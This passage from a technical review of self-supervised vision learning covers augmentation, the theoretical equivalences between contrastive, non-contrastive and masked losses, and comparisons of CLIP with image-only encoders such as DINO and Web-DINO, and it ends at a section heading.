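DINOv2 doesn't need handcrafted invariances when it has enough data, so not every joint-embedding method needs them. Augmentation still changes which properties the features emphasise, and this matters most when data are scarce or a task depends on an altered property. DINOv2 has no negatives, so its success doesn't show that InfoNCE would work as well without handcrafted invariances. Removing DINOv2's masked loss also widened the gap between "original" and "crop only", from 1.0 to 1.9 points on ImageNet and from 2.2 to 4.9 on species.

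Cropping may be special because it removes information and also makes the network relate parts to wholes, even if the two views differ in no other way. As *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* explains, random crops create pairs in which one view is part of the other or lies next to it. Moutakanni and colleagues compare cropping to masking, since a crop hides the pixels outside a frame and a mask hides pixels inside it.

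### What large models ignore

Standard practice has changed little. *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) still describes invariance across augmented views as the main approach in vision, and DINOv3's training includes flips, colour jitter and blur. But the augmentations don't fully predict what information a large model keeps. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) tested how well the layers of several models recognise rotated objects and scenes. On photorealistic scenes, most models did well in their early and middle layers but lost the relevant information towards the last layers. DINOv3 kept it, even though it was trained with the same kinds of augmentation as DINOv2.

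Large models may also lack an invariance that a user wants. *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (Eikenberry, Liu and Lee, 2025) shows that simple methods can add it after training without fine-tuning the model, so the original choice of augmentation need not be final.

Masked-image modelling needs no colour distortion, because a colour histogram alone is little help in filling in hidden patches. In *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025), MAE and I-JEPA predicted rotations better than DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo. In linear probing for recognition, they did no better than DINOv2 and the related method iBOT, despite being much larger. In the same paper, adding a reconstruction task to iBOT and DINOv2 improved rotation prediction and slightly improved recognition, so a network doesn't have to give up one for the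 other.

Handcrafted augmentation can't be the main reason joint-embedding features do better in linear probes. Moutakanni and colleagues trained a network on the 22,000-class ImageNet with cropping as the only augmentation, and it reached 84.0% on the standard ImageNet test and 75.1% on species classification. I-JEPA, a larger network trained on the same images, reached 71.3% and 55.3%, even though its training included random resizing and the crop-only network's did not.

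## Are the different self-supervised losses mathematically equivalent?

Theorists have proved links between the self-supervised losses of SimCLR, VICReg and MAE, although their formulas look quite different. If the losses were equivalent, any differences between the resulting features would have to come from augmentation, architecture or tuning. How strongly a proof supports that conclusion depends on what it shows to be equal. Two losses can agree on every possible set of features, share only their best solution, or merely fit the same general formula.

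### Separating images and decorrelating units

The closest link is between contrastive methods and methods like VICReg. Let $Z$ be the outputs for a batch, with a row for each of $N$ images and a column for each of $M$ units. A contrastive method penalises similarity between rows, and VICReg penalises correlation between columns. Garrido, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Duality Between Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, write the two penalties as

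$$L_{\text{images}}=\sum_{i\neq j}(ZZ^{\top})_{ij}^2,\qquad L_{\text{units}}=\sum_{a\neq b}(Z^{\top}Z)_{ab}^2$$

The matrices $ZZ^{\top}$ and $Z^{\top}Z$ have different sizes, but their squared entries add up to the same total. Both totals equal the trace of $ZZ^{\top}ZZ^{\top}$, since moving a factor from the front of a product to the end doesn't change its trace. The penalties leave out the diagonals, which contain the squared lengths of the rows $r_i$ and columns $c_a$. Therefore

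$$L_{\text{units}}+\sum_a\lVert c_a\rVert^4=L_{\text{images}}+\sum_i\lVert r_i\rVert^4$$

For example, if three images have outputs $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, the penalty on images is 4 and the row term is 6. The penalty on units is 2 and the column term is 8, so both sides equal 10.

If every row has length 1 and all the columns are equally long, the length terms are constants, so the two penalties have the same gradients throughout training and the same minimum. In practice, SimCLR fixes only the row lengths and VICReg roughly fixes only the column lengths. Garrido and colleagues checked how much this matters on 1,024 images. For a SimCLR network with 512 output units, the column term was 2,061, where possible values range from 2,048 to over a million. The columns were therefore almost equally long, although nothing in the loss required it.

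The match is looser for SimCLR's actual loss, which uses exponentials of cosines instead of squares. With unlimited negatives, the cosines between different images have mean zero and variance $1/M$, which is close to what minimizing the squared penalty would produce.

Garrido and colleagues tested the theory by turning VICReg into SimCLR one step at a time. They trained a ResNet-50 with each loss for 100 passes over ImageNet, using the same large projector, and measured accuracy with a linear classifier.

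| Loss | Change from the previous row | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VICReg | – | 68.1 |
| VICReg-exp | Exponentials replace squares | 68.0 |
| VICReg-ctr | Penalty compares images instead of units | 67.9 |
| SimCLR, original settings | More negatives | 66.3 |
| SimCLR, tuned | New temperature and learning rate | 68.6 |

Comparing images instead of units, which is the change the theorem covers, lowered performance by 0.1 points. Giving VICReg a large projector instead of a small one raised it by about 4 points, so the projector, which engineers discard after training, mattered far more than the form of the penalty. Some of SimCLR's earlier deficit also came from a programming error in popular implementations, which divided its gradients by the number of parallel processes.

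The features were also similar, with CKA between networks trained with different losses about as high as between networks trained with the same one. Gwilliam and Shrivastava had reported low CKA between self-supervised methods in 2022. Garrido and colleagues believe this was because those networks had different projectors and augmentations. That is plausible, given how much augmentation affects features, but they didn't vary the projectors and augmentations to test it. If they are right, the rest of the training setup affects the features more than the choice between these losses does.

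Even in the controlled experiments, the heads' outputs used different numbers of dimensions. SimCLR's 512 output units used roughly 256 dimensions with ordinary cosines, about 64 with squared cosines and nearly all 512 with absolute values, though accuracy barely changed across the three.

### The augmentation graph

*Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) derives what a contrastive network would learn from unlimited data. It defines a graph with a node for every possible augmented view. The weight $w_{xx'}$ of the link between two views is the probability that augmenting a random image twice yields that pair. The link between a crop of a cat and a crop of a dog has a weight of almost zero. Two very different photographs of French bulldogs may also share no views, but a chain of intermediate bulldog photographs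 can connect them.

Let $w_x$ be the total weight at view $x$, and let $\bar A$ be the matrix with entries $w_{xx'}/\sqrt{w_xw_{x'}}$. If $F$ is a matrix with a row $\sqrt{w_x}\,f(x)$ for each view, where $f$ is the network, then

$$\lVert \bar A-FF^{\top}\rVert_F^2=\text{const}-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^{\top}f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)^{\top}f(x^-))^2\big]$$

Here $x$ and $x^+$ are views of the same image, and $x^-$ is an independent view. The middle term is the cross term from expanding the square. It is an average over matching pairs because $w_{xx'}$ is the probability of drawing such a pair. The last term is an average over independent pairs, whose probability is $w_xw_{x'}$. HaoChen and colleagues call the two terms that depend on $f$ the spectral contrastive loss. It resembles SimCLR's loss, but uses an average of squares instead of the logarithm of a sum of exponentials.

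Minimising this loss is therefore the same as approximating $\bar A$ with only $k$ output units. The best approximation uses the $k$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every view, and its eigenvalue is close to 1 when views of the same image nearly always get similar numbers.

Suppose that, in the example of red and blue cars and birds, augmentation switches the colour of a view 10% of the time and never changes a car into a bird. Patterns that depend only on type have eigenvalue 1, while those that separate the colours have eigenvalue $(0.9-0.1)^2=0.64$. A network with two output units encodes only type, while one with four also encodes colour, at $\sqrt{0.64}=0.8$ times the strength of type. If augmentation switches the colour half the time, the colour eigenvalue is 0, and the network does not encode colour however many units it has.

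HaoChen and colleagues also proved that a linear probe on the best features has an error of at most about $\alpha/\rho^2$, where $\alpha$ is the chance that a view no longer shows its image's class. The value of $\rho$ is large when the graph is hard to cut into more than about $k/2$ weakly connected parts. The main theorem assumes unlimited data, a network flexible enough to represent the best solution, and training that finds it. A second theorem extends the guarantee to a finite number of images. Neither theorem explains how ordinary training would find such a solution.

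### How much the best solution leaves open

In a real training set, two images almost never share an augmented view, as HaoChen and colleagues point out. The graph is then just a large number of separate clusters, one for each image. This matters for a second set of results, by Balestriero and LeCun (2022), in *Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Recover Global and Local Spectral Embedding Methods*. They work with a finite set of $N$ views and a matrix $G$ in which $G_{ij}=1$ if $i$ and $j$ are views of the same image. VICReg's matching term can then be written as

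$$\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2=2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(Z^{\top}(D-G)Z\big)$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix that counts each view's partners. For a version of VICReg with a slightly simpler variance penalty, they found the best features exactly. These are the leading eigenvectors, scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues, of

$$I-\tfrac1N\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}-\tfrac{\gamma}{\alpha}(D-G)$$

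where $\gamma$ is the weight on matching and $\alpha$ is the weight on the variance and covariance penalties.

VICReg, SimCLR and Barlow Twins (another method that decorrelates units) all recover patterns from $G$, but they don't all have the same best solution. With two views of each image, a centred pattern that gives both views the same number has eigenvalue 1, and one that gives them opposite numbers has eigenvalue $1-2\gamma/\alpha$. When $\gamma/\alpha=0.1$, the second eigenvalue is 0.8, so VICReg keeps differences between views if it has units left over. When $\gamma/\alpha=0.5$, the eigenvalue is 0 and VICReg discards them. According to Balestriero and LeCun, SimCLR and Barlow Twins can't keep these differences, because their best features have exactly as many dimensions as $G$ has independent patterns. They therefore recommend VICReg with weak matching when the augmentations don't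 suit the later task.

If $G$ instead links all images of the same class, the best self-supervised features match the supervised ones up to a rotation, so the learned features depend heavily on which images count as related.

The results also imply that the loss alone cannot explain why self-supervised features are useful. For ImageNet, about 1.3 million independent patterns, one per image, give all views of an image the same number, and all of them have eigenvalue 1. A typical projector has a few thousand output units, and any few thousand of these patterns minimise the loss equally well, including patterns that assign each photograph a random number. Two networks could therefore both reach the minimum and have almost nothing in common. Real networks learn useful and often similar features, so the architecture and the training algorithm must play a large part in determining which patterns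 a network learns.

### Masked reconstruction as hidden matching

*How Mask Matters* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2022) argues that MAE implicitly matches pairs of views, even though it never compares them directly. Each pair consists of two sets of visible patches that share the same hidden target. For example, if two cars look different in their visible patches but have identical hidden patches, MAE has to produce the same output for both, which should bring their features together.

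Let $h$ be the encoder and decoder together, $x_1$ the visible patches and $x_1^+$ another set of visible patches with the same hidden target. The theorem states that

$$L_{\text{MAE}}\ \ge\ -\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(x_1)^{\top}h(x_1^+)\big]-\varepsilon+\text{const}$$

The proof first treats reconstruction as matching the decoder's output with the hidden patches, then uses an inequality to turn this into matching between inputs that share a target. It assumes that outputs have a fixed length and that, for any reasonable decoder, some encoder could reproduce an unmasked input with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. To extend the result to the encoder's features, it must also assume that the decoder never stretches or shrinks distances by more than a fixed factor.

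This is much weaker than the duality between SimCLR and VICReg. A low reconstruction loss implies good matching, but good matching doesn't imply a low reconstruction loss. The pairs also have to agree on every hidden patch. MAE hides 147 of 196 patches, and two real photographs will practically never agree on all 147. In an actual training set, almost every input is therefore paired only with itself, and the bound doesn't constrain how different images relate. The argument becomes informative only if near matches count. Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence for that version. On CIFAR-10, the ratio of the average distance between images of the same class to the distance between classes was lowest when they masked 70% of each image, close to MAE's 75%.

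Zhang and colleagues also found that MAE's features undergo dimensional collapse during training. To counter this, they added a term to MAE's loss that spreads images out, as contrastive losses do. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 55.4% to 58.5% for a mid-sized transformer and from 62.2% to 65.8% for a large one, while accuracy after fine-tuning hardly changed. This supports the idea that MAE lacks something contrastive methods have. But a gain of 3 or 4 points is much smaller than MAE's 10-point deficit against DINO in Shekhar and colleagues' comparison, and the theory doesn't explain why MAE starts to differ from contrastive networks in such early layers.

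Later work has extended the argument without removing this limitation. *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)* (2026) applies the argument to masked pretraining more generally. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) studies the narrower statistical question of how reusing a limited set of masks affects what a masked autoencoder recovers.

### One formula for 23 methods

The broadest unification comes from Alshammari, Hershey and colleagues (2025), in *I-Con*. For each item $i$, they define a target distribution $p(j\mid i)$ over the items that should be its neighbours, and a distribution $q(j\mid i)$ computed from the learned features. The loss is the average mismatch between the two, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

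$$L=\sum_i\sum_j p(j\mid i)\,\log\frac{p(j\mid i)}{q(j\mid i)}$$

Different choices of $p$ and $q$ give different methods. The table shows the targets for a photograph of a red car.

| Method | Where $p$ puts its probability | How the network computes $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | The other view of the same photograph | Softmax over similarities to other views |
| Supervised contrastive learning | All other car photographs, equally | Softmax over similarities to other images |
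| Supervised cross-entropy | The class "car" | Softmax over similarities to class vectors |
| CLIP | The photograph's caption | Softmax over similarities to captions |

When $p$ puts all its probability on one item, the formula reduces to the familiar cross-entropy loss.

Alshammari and colleagues fit at least 23 methods into this scheme, including masked language modelling, though they don't list masked-image reconstruction. VICReg fits only without its covariance term, which the duality with contrastive learning depends on. The scheme also includes $k$-means clustering and principal component analysis, which we wouldn't expect to produce the same features as SimCLR. Fitting the formula therefore implies very little about what a method learns, because the differences between methods are all in $p$ and $q$.

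The scheme does offer a way to transfer techniques between methods. Alshammari and colleagues took a correction for misleading negatives from contrastive learning and applied it to clustering, which improved accuracy at classifying ImageNet without labels by 8% over the previous best. The scheme can also work with measures of mismatch other than KL divergence, and *Beyond I-Con* (2025) explores some of them.

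### When equal predictions imply equal features

If two models trained on the same task make identical predictions, we can sometimes prove that their features are related. Suppose a model gives answer $y$ to input $x$ with probability

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)^{\top}g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)^{\top}g(y')}}$$

where $f(x)$ is the last-layer representation and $g(y)$ is a learned vector for each answer, such as each possible next word. Let a second model with $f'$ and $g'$ give exactly the same probabilities. The ratio between the probabilities of any two answers must then agree, and in this ratio the sum in the denominator cancels:

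$$f(x)^{\top}\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big)=f'(x)^{\top}\big(g'(y)-g'(y_0)\big)$$

If the representations have $k$ dimensions and there are $k$ answers whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models, we get $k$ equations. Solving them gives $f(x)=Af'(x)$, with the same invertible matrix $A$ for every input. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved this in 2021 for a broad family of models that includes causal language models. Theorists call such features identifiable up to a linear map.

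A model can meet the condition only if it has more possible answers than its representation has dimensions. A language model with 50,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions can easily meet it, but a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet can't, because it has 2,048 units before the classifier and only 1,000 classes. The difference vectors span at most 999 directions, so the predictions leave at least 1,049 unconstrained. Reizinger and colleagues later extended identifiability to supervised classification with cross-entropy by making assumptions about the data instead, for example that the hidden variables behind the images cluster by class. Under those assumptions, a classifier recovers the variables up to a linear map.

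Features that agree up to a linear map can still have a low CKA, because a linear map can stretch some directions much more than others. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the training procedure can determine which map relates two runs. They trained linear autoencoders from different random starting points. Without weight decay or another safeguard, the stretching depended on the starting parameters, and none of 48 pairs of runs reached a CKA of 0.99 at any finite sample size. With weight decay, the runs agreed reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples. These networks all had the same objective, so a difference in CKA needn't come from the objective.

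Real models never make exactly the same predictions, and the guarantee doesn't hold when predictions differ even slightly. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between two models' predictions can be arbitrarily small while their representations remain dissimilar. The proof scales up the models' vectors, which makes their predictions more and more confident.

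For example, two models might each space five classes evenly around a circle, with each image's features pointing at its class. In one model, the neighbours of "dog" are "cat" and "bird", while in the other they are "car" and "bus". No linear map turns one arrangement into the other. The KL divergence between the models' predictions is about 0.022 if the right class scores 10, but only about 0.00004 if it scores 20, because both models then give almost all the probability to the right class. Their features still differ, but the information about which classes are alike is in the tiny probabilities of wrong answers, which barely affect the divergence. Similar losses or accuracies are therefore poor evidence of similar features, even for networks trained on the same task.

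### Same order, different distances

Two contrastive losses can also learn the same relationships but represent them with different distances. Shi and colleagues prove this for an idealised model with finitely many inputs. Each pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$ has a similarity $K(x,x')$, with $K(x,x)=1$. The partner of $x$ is drawn with probability proportional to $P(x')\,e^{K(x,x')/t}$, where $P(x')$ is how common $x'$ is and $t$ is a temperature. One learner minimises InfoNCE at temperature $t$, and the other minimises the spectral contrastive loss.

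Both learners have to estimate how much more often two inputs occur together than they would by chance. InfoNCE puts similarities in an exponent, so its features encode the logarithm of this ratio, which gives back $K$. The spectral loss encodes the ratio itself. After scaling every vector to length 1, the squared distances $D$ of the InfoNCE learner become, for the spectral learner,

$$g(D)=2\big(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\big)$$

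For $t=0.5$, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73. The function is increasing, so it preserves the order of the distances and every input keeps its nearest neighbours. But the larger squared distance is now only about 1.4 times the smaller one instead of twice, and CKA stays below 1 however much data the learners have.

The proof assumes that every input has the same normalising constant in the formula for drawing partners, and that the learners reach the exact minimum of their losses. Under these conditions, simulations matched the theory well. The two learners ranked all the distances among eight test inputs in the same order in none of 96 pairs of runs with up to 268 million examples, but in 94 of 96 with 17 billion. The difference between their scaled distances settled at the predicted value and did not shrink with more data.

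Shi and colleagues found that trained networks did not follow the theory. They trained networks with each loss on 500,000 images from CIFAR-5m, a large synthetic version of CIFAR-10. In all 64 pairs, the two networks differed even in which images were nearest neighbours. If the theorem described these networks, an increasing curve like $g$ would account for the difference in their distances. After the best straight-line fit, such a curve removed a median of only 15% of the remaining mismatch, compared with 100% in a control where the theorem holds exactly. So the networks had learned partly different relationships between images, and their different distance scales accounted for only a small part of the mismatch.

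The idealised model also predicts that lowering InfoNCE's temperature just rescales all distances by the same factor. But in the earlier experiment with two handwritten digits, temperature strongly affected whether SimCLR encoded the smaller digit. Real networks have limited capacity and don't reach the exact minimum, and much of the difference between objectives seems to come from these limits.

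### What "equivalent" lets us say

The penalties that prevent collapse in SimCLR and VICReg can fairly be called equivalent, provided the output norms are well controlled. Experiments support this when everything else in training is the same, with the two losses giving similar accuracy and similar representations as measured by CKA. It would be reasonable to choose between them for convenience and focus on the projector and augmentations.

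The word "equivalent" is misleading for MAE and contrastive learning, which are related by a one-way inequality, and for the methods in I-Con, which share a template. Even when two losses have the same best solution, they usually determine it only up to a rotation or a linear map, and on a finite dataset they may barely constrain it. A proof that two losses share a best solution can support a claim about what a linear probe could read from ideal features, but we still have to measure whether two trained networks have the same neighbours, distances or individual units.

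## Does training on captions give a vision model features that images alone do not?

In I-Con's scheme, CLIP and SimCLR differ mainly in that CLIP matches a photograph with a caption, while SimCLR matches it with a second view of the same photograph. Captions can link pictures that look nothing alike. Cropping and colour distortion can't turn a photograph of a spider into a drawing of Spider-Man or the printed word "spider", but people may well write similar captions for all three. Early evidence suggested that captions give CLIP features that images alone don't, but since 2025 researchers have found several of those features in networks trained without captions.

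### Units that read, and pairs that CLIP confuses

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied single units near the end of CLIP's image encoder. One unit responded to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to drawings of him, and to pictures of the word "spider". Another responded to the colour yellow and to pictures of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". By contrast, a face-detecting unit in Inception v1, an older image classifier, barely responded to drawn faces or text.

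These units also make CLIP easy to fool. When the word "iPod" was written eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5%. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, describes a unit that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, which made it possible to get CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank.

Goh and colleagues think that the text encoder learns abstract topics from captions, so the image encoder has to learn visual counterparts to match them. The contrastive loss doesn't seem essential, because they found what seemed to be similar features in an early version of CLIP trained with a language-modelling objective. An ordinary image classifier is trained on pictures containing much less writing than CLIP's, so we can't tell from comparing the two whether the captions or the pictures are responsible for CLIP's features. Goh and colleagues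 also acknowledged that earlier models might contain similar units that nobody had found.

Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, looked for visual differences that CLIP misses. They searched two image collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. They chose 150 pairs and wrote questions about the visible differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model had to answer both questions about a pair correctly, so guessing would score 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, while most of the vision-language models then available, many of which used CLIP as their image encoder, scored below 25% on the pairs. Tong and colleagues sorted the differences into nine kinds and found that larger CLIP models and more training data helped with only two, "colour and appearance" and "state and condition".

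This test favours DINOv2 by design, because every pair is one that DINOv2 separates and CLIP doesn't. A search in the other direction would have found pairs that DINOv2 confuses. CLIP's encoder may also retain some of the detail that distinguishes the images in a pair, but give it little weight in the output. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) describes features found in CLIP with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as sums of items from a large dictionary. The earlier layers mainly encode colours and simple patterns, the middle ones objects, and the later ones whole scenes.

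When Tong and colleagues blended CLIP and DINOv2 features in a vision-language model, increasing DINOv2's share improved the answers about these pairs until the share reached about 75%, but it made the model worse at following instructions. Making CLIP more like DINOv2 has had only modest benefits. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) reports gains of 2 to 3 points on a version of the test that asks CLIP to match pictures with short descriptions.

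### Ten million images, with and without captions

CLIP and DINOv2 were trained on different images, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of captions. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) was an early attempt to isolate it, comparing CLIP with SimCLR using the same ResNet-50 encoder. According to the summary in *CapText* (2023), neither method was strictly better. In some cases SimCLR couldn't match CLIP however many images it was trained on, and in others captions hurt performance.

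In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with vision transformers. They trained CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million web images for 20 passes each, with the same architecture and learning rate. They fitted linear probes and connected each encoder to a language model, Vicuna, to answer multiple-choice questions about pictures.

| Test | CLIP (%) | DINO (%) |
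|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, linear probe | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| Flowers, linear probe | 78.7 | 80.7 |
| Birds, linear probe | 52.3 | 43.0 |
| Car models, linear probe | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| Questions about text in images | 47.5 | 40.0 |
| Questions about charts and documents | 33.2 | 33.1 |
| General questions | 46.2 | 46.2 |

CLIP beat DINO by 20 points on cars, even though the two encoders have equal ImageNet accuracy. This is probably because captions often name a car's make and model, so CLIP's loss rewards telling similar cars apart. DINO's loss rewards recognising that two crops come from the same photograph, and the paintwork or the street behind the car may be enough for that. But captions don't help with every set of fine-grained categories, since DINO was slightly better on flowers.

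CLIP's advantage in reading has a similar explanation. Captions often repeat the words in a picture, so an encoder that can read a shop sign will find the right caption more easily. The size of the advantage depends on the language model. When Liu and colleagues replaced Vicuna with Qwen2, the gap on text questions shrank from 7.5 points to 3.8, while a new gap of 3.9 points appeared on general questions. Changing the form of language supervision made little difference. CLIP's average over all the questions fell slightly with SigLIP's loss, or with a pretrained language model as the text encoder.

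They also searched for image pairs whose embeddings were similar in one encoder but not the other. Pairs similar only in CLIP tended to show the same kind of object or the same printed text, while pairs similar only in DINO shared colours and styles. A separate test on pictures of different letters and digits supported the finding about text. CLIP separated the characters better, with an average cosine similarity of 0.713 compared with 0.877 in DINO.

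The evidence about colour and style is much weaker. In the follow-up test, the average similarity between simple patterns such as grids and dots was only slightly lower in DINO (0.478) than in CLIP (0.497), and the patterns tested neither colour schemes nor artistic styles. It would also be a little surprising if DINO relied more on colour, because its training distorts colours and CLIP's doesn't. Liu and colleagues also noticed that DINO was less sensitive than CLIP to an object's orientation, although orientation was one of the things CLIP missed in Tong and colleagues' pairs. So the weaknesses found by searching for disagreements between two encoders can depend on which encoders and pictures are used.

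### Two billion images

At 10 million images, captions help with reading text and distinguishing some fine categories. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, tested whether this advantage lasts with more data. They took two billion captioned web images from MetaCLIP, a dataset used in an open reproduction of CLIP. They trained CLIP on the images and captions, and two other families of networks on the images alone. The first, Web-DINO, follows DINOv2's training method, and the second, Web-MAE, follows MAE's.

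To test each encoder, they froze it, connected it to the same language model (Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters) and trained the language model to answer questions about pictures. They then scored the combined model on 16 benchmarks, four of which involve reading text, charts or documents. The table gives average scores for encoders trained for one pass over the two billion images.

| Encoder parameters | All tasks: Web-DINO | All tasks: CLIP | Text tasks: Web-DINO | Text tasks: Web-MAE | Text tasks: CLIP |
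|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.0 | 52.3 | 23.3 | 26.5 | 36.5 |
| 2 billion | 50.8 | 53.0 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| 3 billion | 51.7 | 53.2 | 28.3 | 31.1 | 36.8 |
| 5 billion | 52.8 | 52.5 | 30.2 | 32.7 | 34.9 |
| 7 billion | 53.9 | 53.0 | 31.4 | – | 35.3 |

CLIP gained almost nothing from extra parameters, while Web-DINO improved with each increase in size and overtook CLIP on the overall average at 5 billion parameters. On text, the largest Web-DINO was still 4 points behind and caught up only with further training. After training on eight billion images, counting repeats, it scored 39.4 on text and 55.2 overall, compared with 37.3 and 54.8 for a public MetaCLIP model trained on 12.8 billion.

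As training went from two to eight billion images, the score for outlining objects with a linear probe fell from 49.1 to 42.1. Extra training also degraded DINOv3's patch tokens.

The objective mattered even between two methods that used no captions. Web-MAE did better than Web-DINO on questions that required reading text in images, at every model size for which there are results, but it did worse on the other kinds of question. This is probably because filling in a half-hidden sign requires the shapes of the letters, while a network can match two crops of a street without recognizing any text.

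Fan and colleagues also tested models on Tong and colleagues' 150 pairs that CLIP confuses. With 1 billion parameters, Web-DINO and CLIP both got 37.3% of the pairs right, and with 7 billion, Web-DINO got 48.0% and CLIP 39.3%. A public SigLIP model, trained on captions, scored 47.3%, as did DINOv2 at the same image resolution. So caption training doesn't necessarily prevent a model from answering these questions, even if image-only training benefits more from size.

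### Pictures with text in them

Web-DINO can learn to read only if its training images contain writing. When Fan and colleagues trained it on ImageNet, which consists mostly of pictures of single objects, its text score stayed at about 20 or 21 however large they made the network. To test the role of writing, they used a small vision-language model to filter two billion web images for readable text, and half passed. A stricter filter, for charts, tables and documents, kept 1.3%, or about 26 million images.

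They trained 2-billion-parameter networks on each selection, repeating images so that every network saw two billion in total. Web-DINO's text score rose from 26.8 on the full data to 33.2 with the first filter and 40.4 with the second, stricter one. CLIP scored 36.1 on the full data. An image-only network can outperform CLIP at reading if it sees enough text, but they didn't train CLIP on the filtered images, and doing so might have raised its score too. The stricter filter also lowered Web-DINO's score on general questions from 72.8 to 70.7.

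Fan and colleagues suggest that image-only features work well with language models because they become more like a language model's features as training grows. They measured this similarity on pictures and captions from Wikipedia, using a nearest-neighbour comparison like the one Huh and colleagues proposed. The overlap with two Llama models was higher for Web-DINO than for DINOv2 at the same size. It rose slightly with more parameters and most with more images. Question-answering scores followed a similar trend, but this doesn't show that one caused the other, because both could result from seeing more kinds of object and more writing in the images.

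### Does an image-only network know what words mean?

A network can recognise the letters in "Berlin" without representing any connection with Germany. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, tested for such connections by printing 1,561 words, names and made-up words onto photographs. They used the same 96 backgrounds for each word. They also made a control for every picture by scrambling the letters into a texture in the same place. With $f$ the encoder, $x_s\oplus w$ the word $w$ on background $s$ and $\tilde w_s$ its scrambled version, the representation of a word is

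$$\tau_w=\hat\tau_w-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\hat\tau_v,\qquad \hat\tau_w=\frac{1}{96}\sum_{s}\big[f(x_s\oplus w)-f(x_s\oplus\tilde w_s)\big]$$

where $V$ is the whole vocabulary. Subtracting the control removes most of the effect of the background, and subtracting the vocabulary mean removes the response that all the words have in common.

In DINOv3-H, one of the two largest DINOv3 networks, the closest word to "germany" was "berlin". In the largest DINOv2 network, the closest words were "meatloaf", "gatorade" and "heineken", which are similar to "germany" in length and shape. The table shows how often a country's capital, a word's synonym, or a word one letter different was among the ten nearest words. The last column shows, for 200 object names, how often a printed name such as "tiger" had the right kind of photograph among its ten nearest, out of 1,000 ImageNet classes.

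| Network | Capital (%) | Synonym (%) | One letter different (%) | Matching photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-H | 60.0 | 6.0 | 60.7 | 64.5 |
| DINOv3-7B | 60.0 | 10.0 | 62.0 | 32.5 |
| DINOv2-G | 0.0 | 1.3 | 36.7 | 0.5 |
| Web-DINO-1B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 54.7 | 2.0 |
| CLIP-B | 55.0 | 20.0 | 85.3 | 85.5 |
| SigLIP2-B | 18.3 | 6.0 | 94.7 | 63.0 |
| Untrained transformer | 1.7 | 0.7 | 33.3 | 0.5 |

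DINOv3 leads CLIP-B on capitals by only three countries out of 60, so it is best to call them equal. When Gjølbye and colleagues started from the capital and looked for the country, the two DINOv3 networks did worse and CLIP-B did better. SigLIP 2 was trained on captions but scored low, so training on captions doesn't guarantee this feature.

The last column shows that DINOv3-H, which was trained without captions, places the printed word "tiger" near photographs of tigers. This is relevant to Goh and colleagues' discovery. Text in the tiger photographs doesn't explain the result, which was almost unchanged (65.1%) when the class representations came only from images with no detected text. But the result concerns directions in the final layer, so it doesn't show that DINOv3 has single units like the Spider-Man one.

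Words with related meanings often have similar spellings, which could produce false positives. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore excluded pairs that share a root, and checked that related words shared hardly more letters than random pairs of the same length. For nouns and brand names, they sorted the words into four groups by spelling, with equal numbers from each category in every group, so the group alone couldn't predict the category. They also shuffled the category labels among words of similar length. In the two large DINOv3 networks, as in CLIP-B and SigLIP2-B, nouns and brands were closer to others of their own category than in any of 2,000 shuffles. The untrained transformer is a further check because it can respond only to how the words look.

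Spelling still outweighs meaning in all the image encoders. For each of 150 words, Gjølbye and colleagues tested whether an encoder placed the word closer to a synonym or to a word that differed by one letter. For "torch", the synonym was "flashlight" and the other word was "touch". The synonym was closer in only 17 cases for DINOv3-7B and 13 for CLIP-B, but in 124 for Qwen3-8B, a text encoder given the words as text. No image encoder reliably placed synonyms closer than antonyms either.

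CLIP-B's lead on synonyms comes mostly from abstract words. If we count a success in either direction, DINOv3-7B matched 17 of 75 concrete words to their synonyms but only 5 of 75 abstract ones, while CLIP-B matched 15 and 17. Pictures of torches may help a network connect "torch" with "flashlight", but no obvious picture would do the same for an abstract word. CLIP-B was also the only network that clearly combined two clues. When a picture contained both "input" and "sound", for example, each word brought CLIP-B's representation closer to "microphone" than to the alternatives. This result is tentative because there were only 12 independent sets of clues.

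### What captions still make easier

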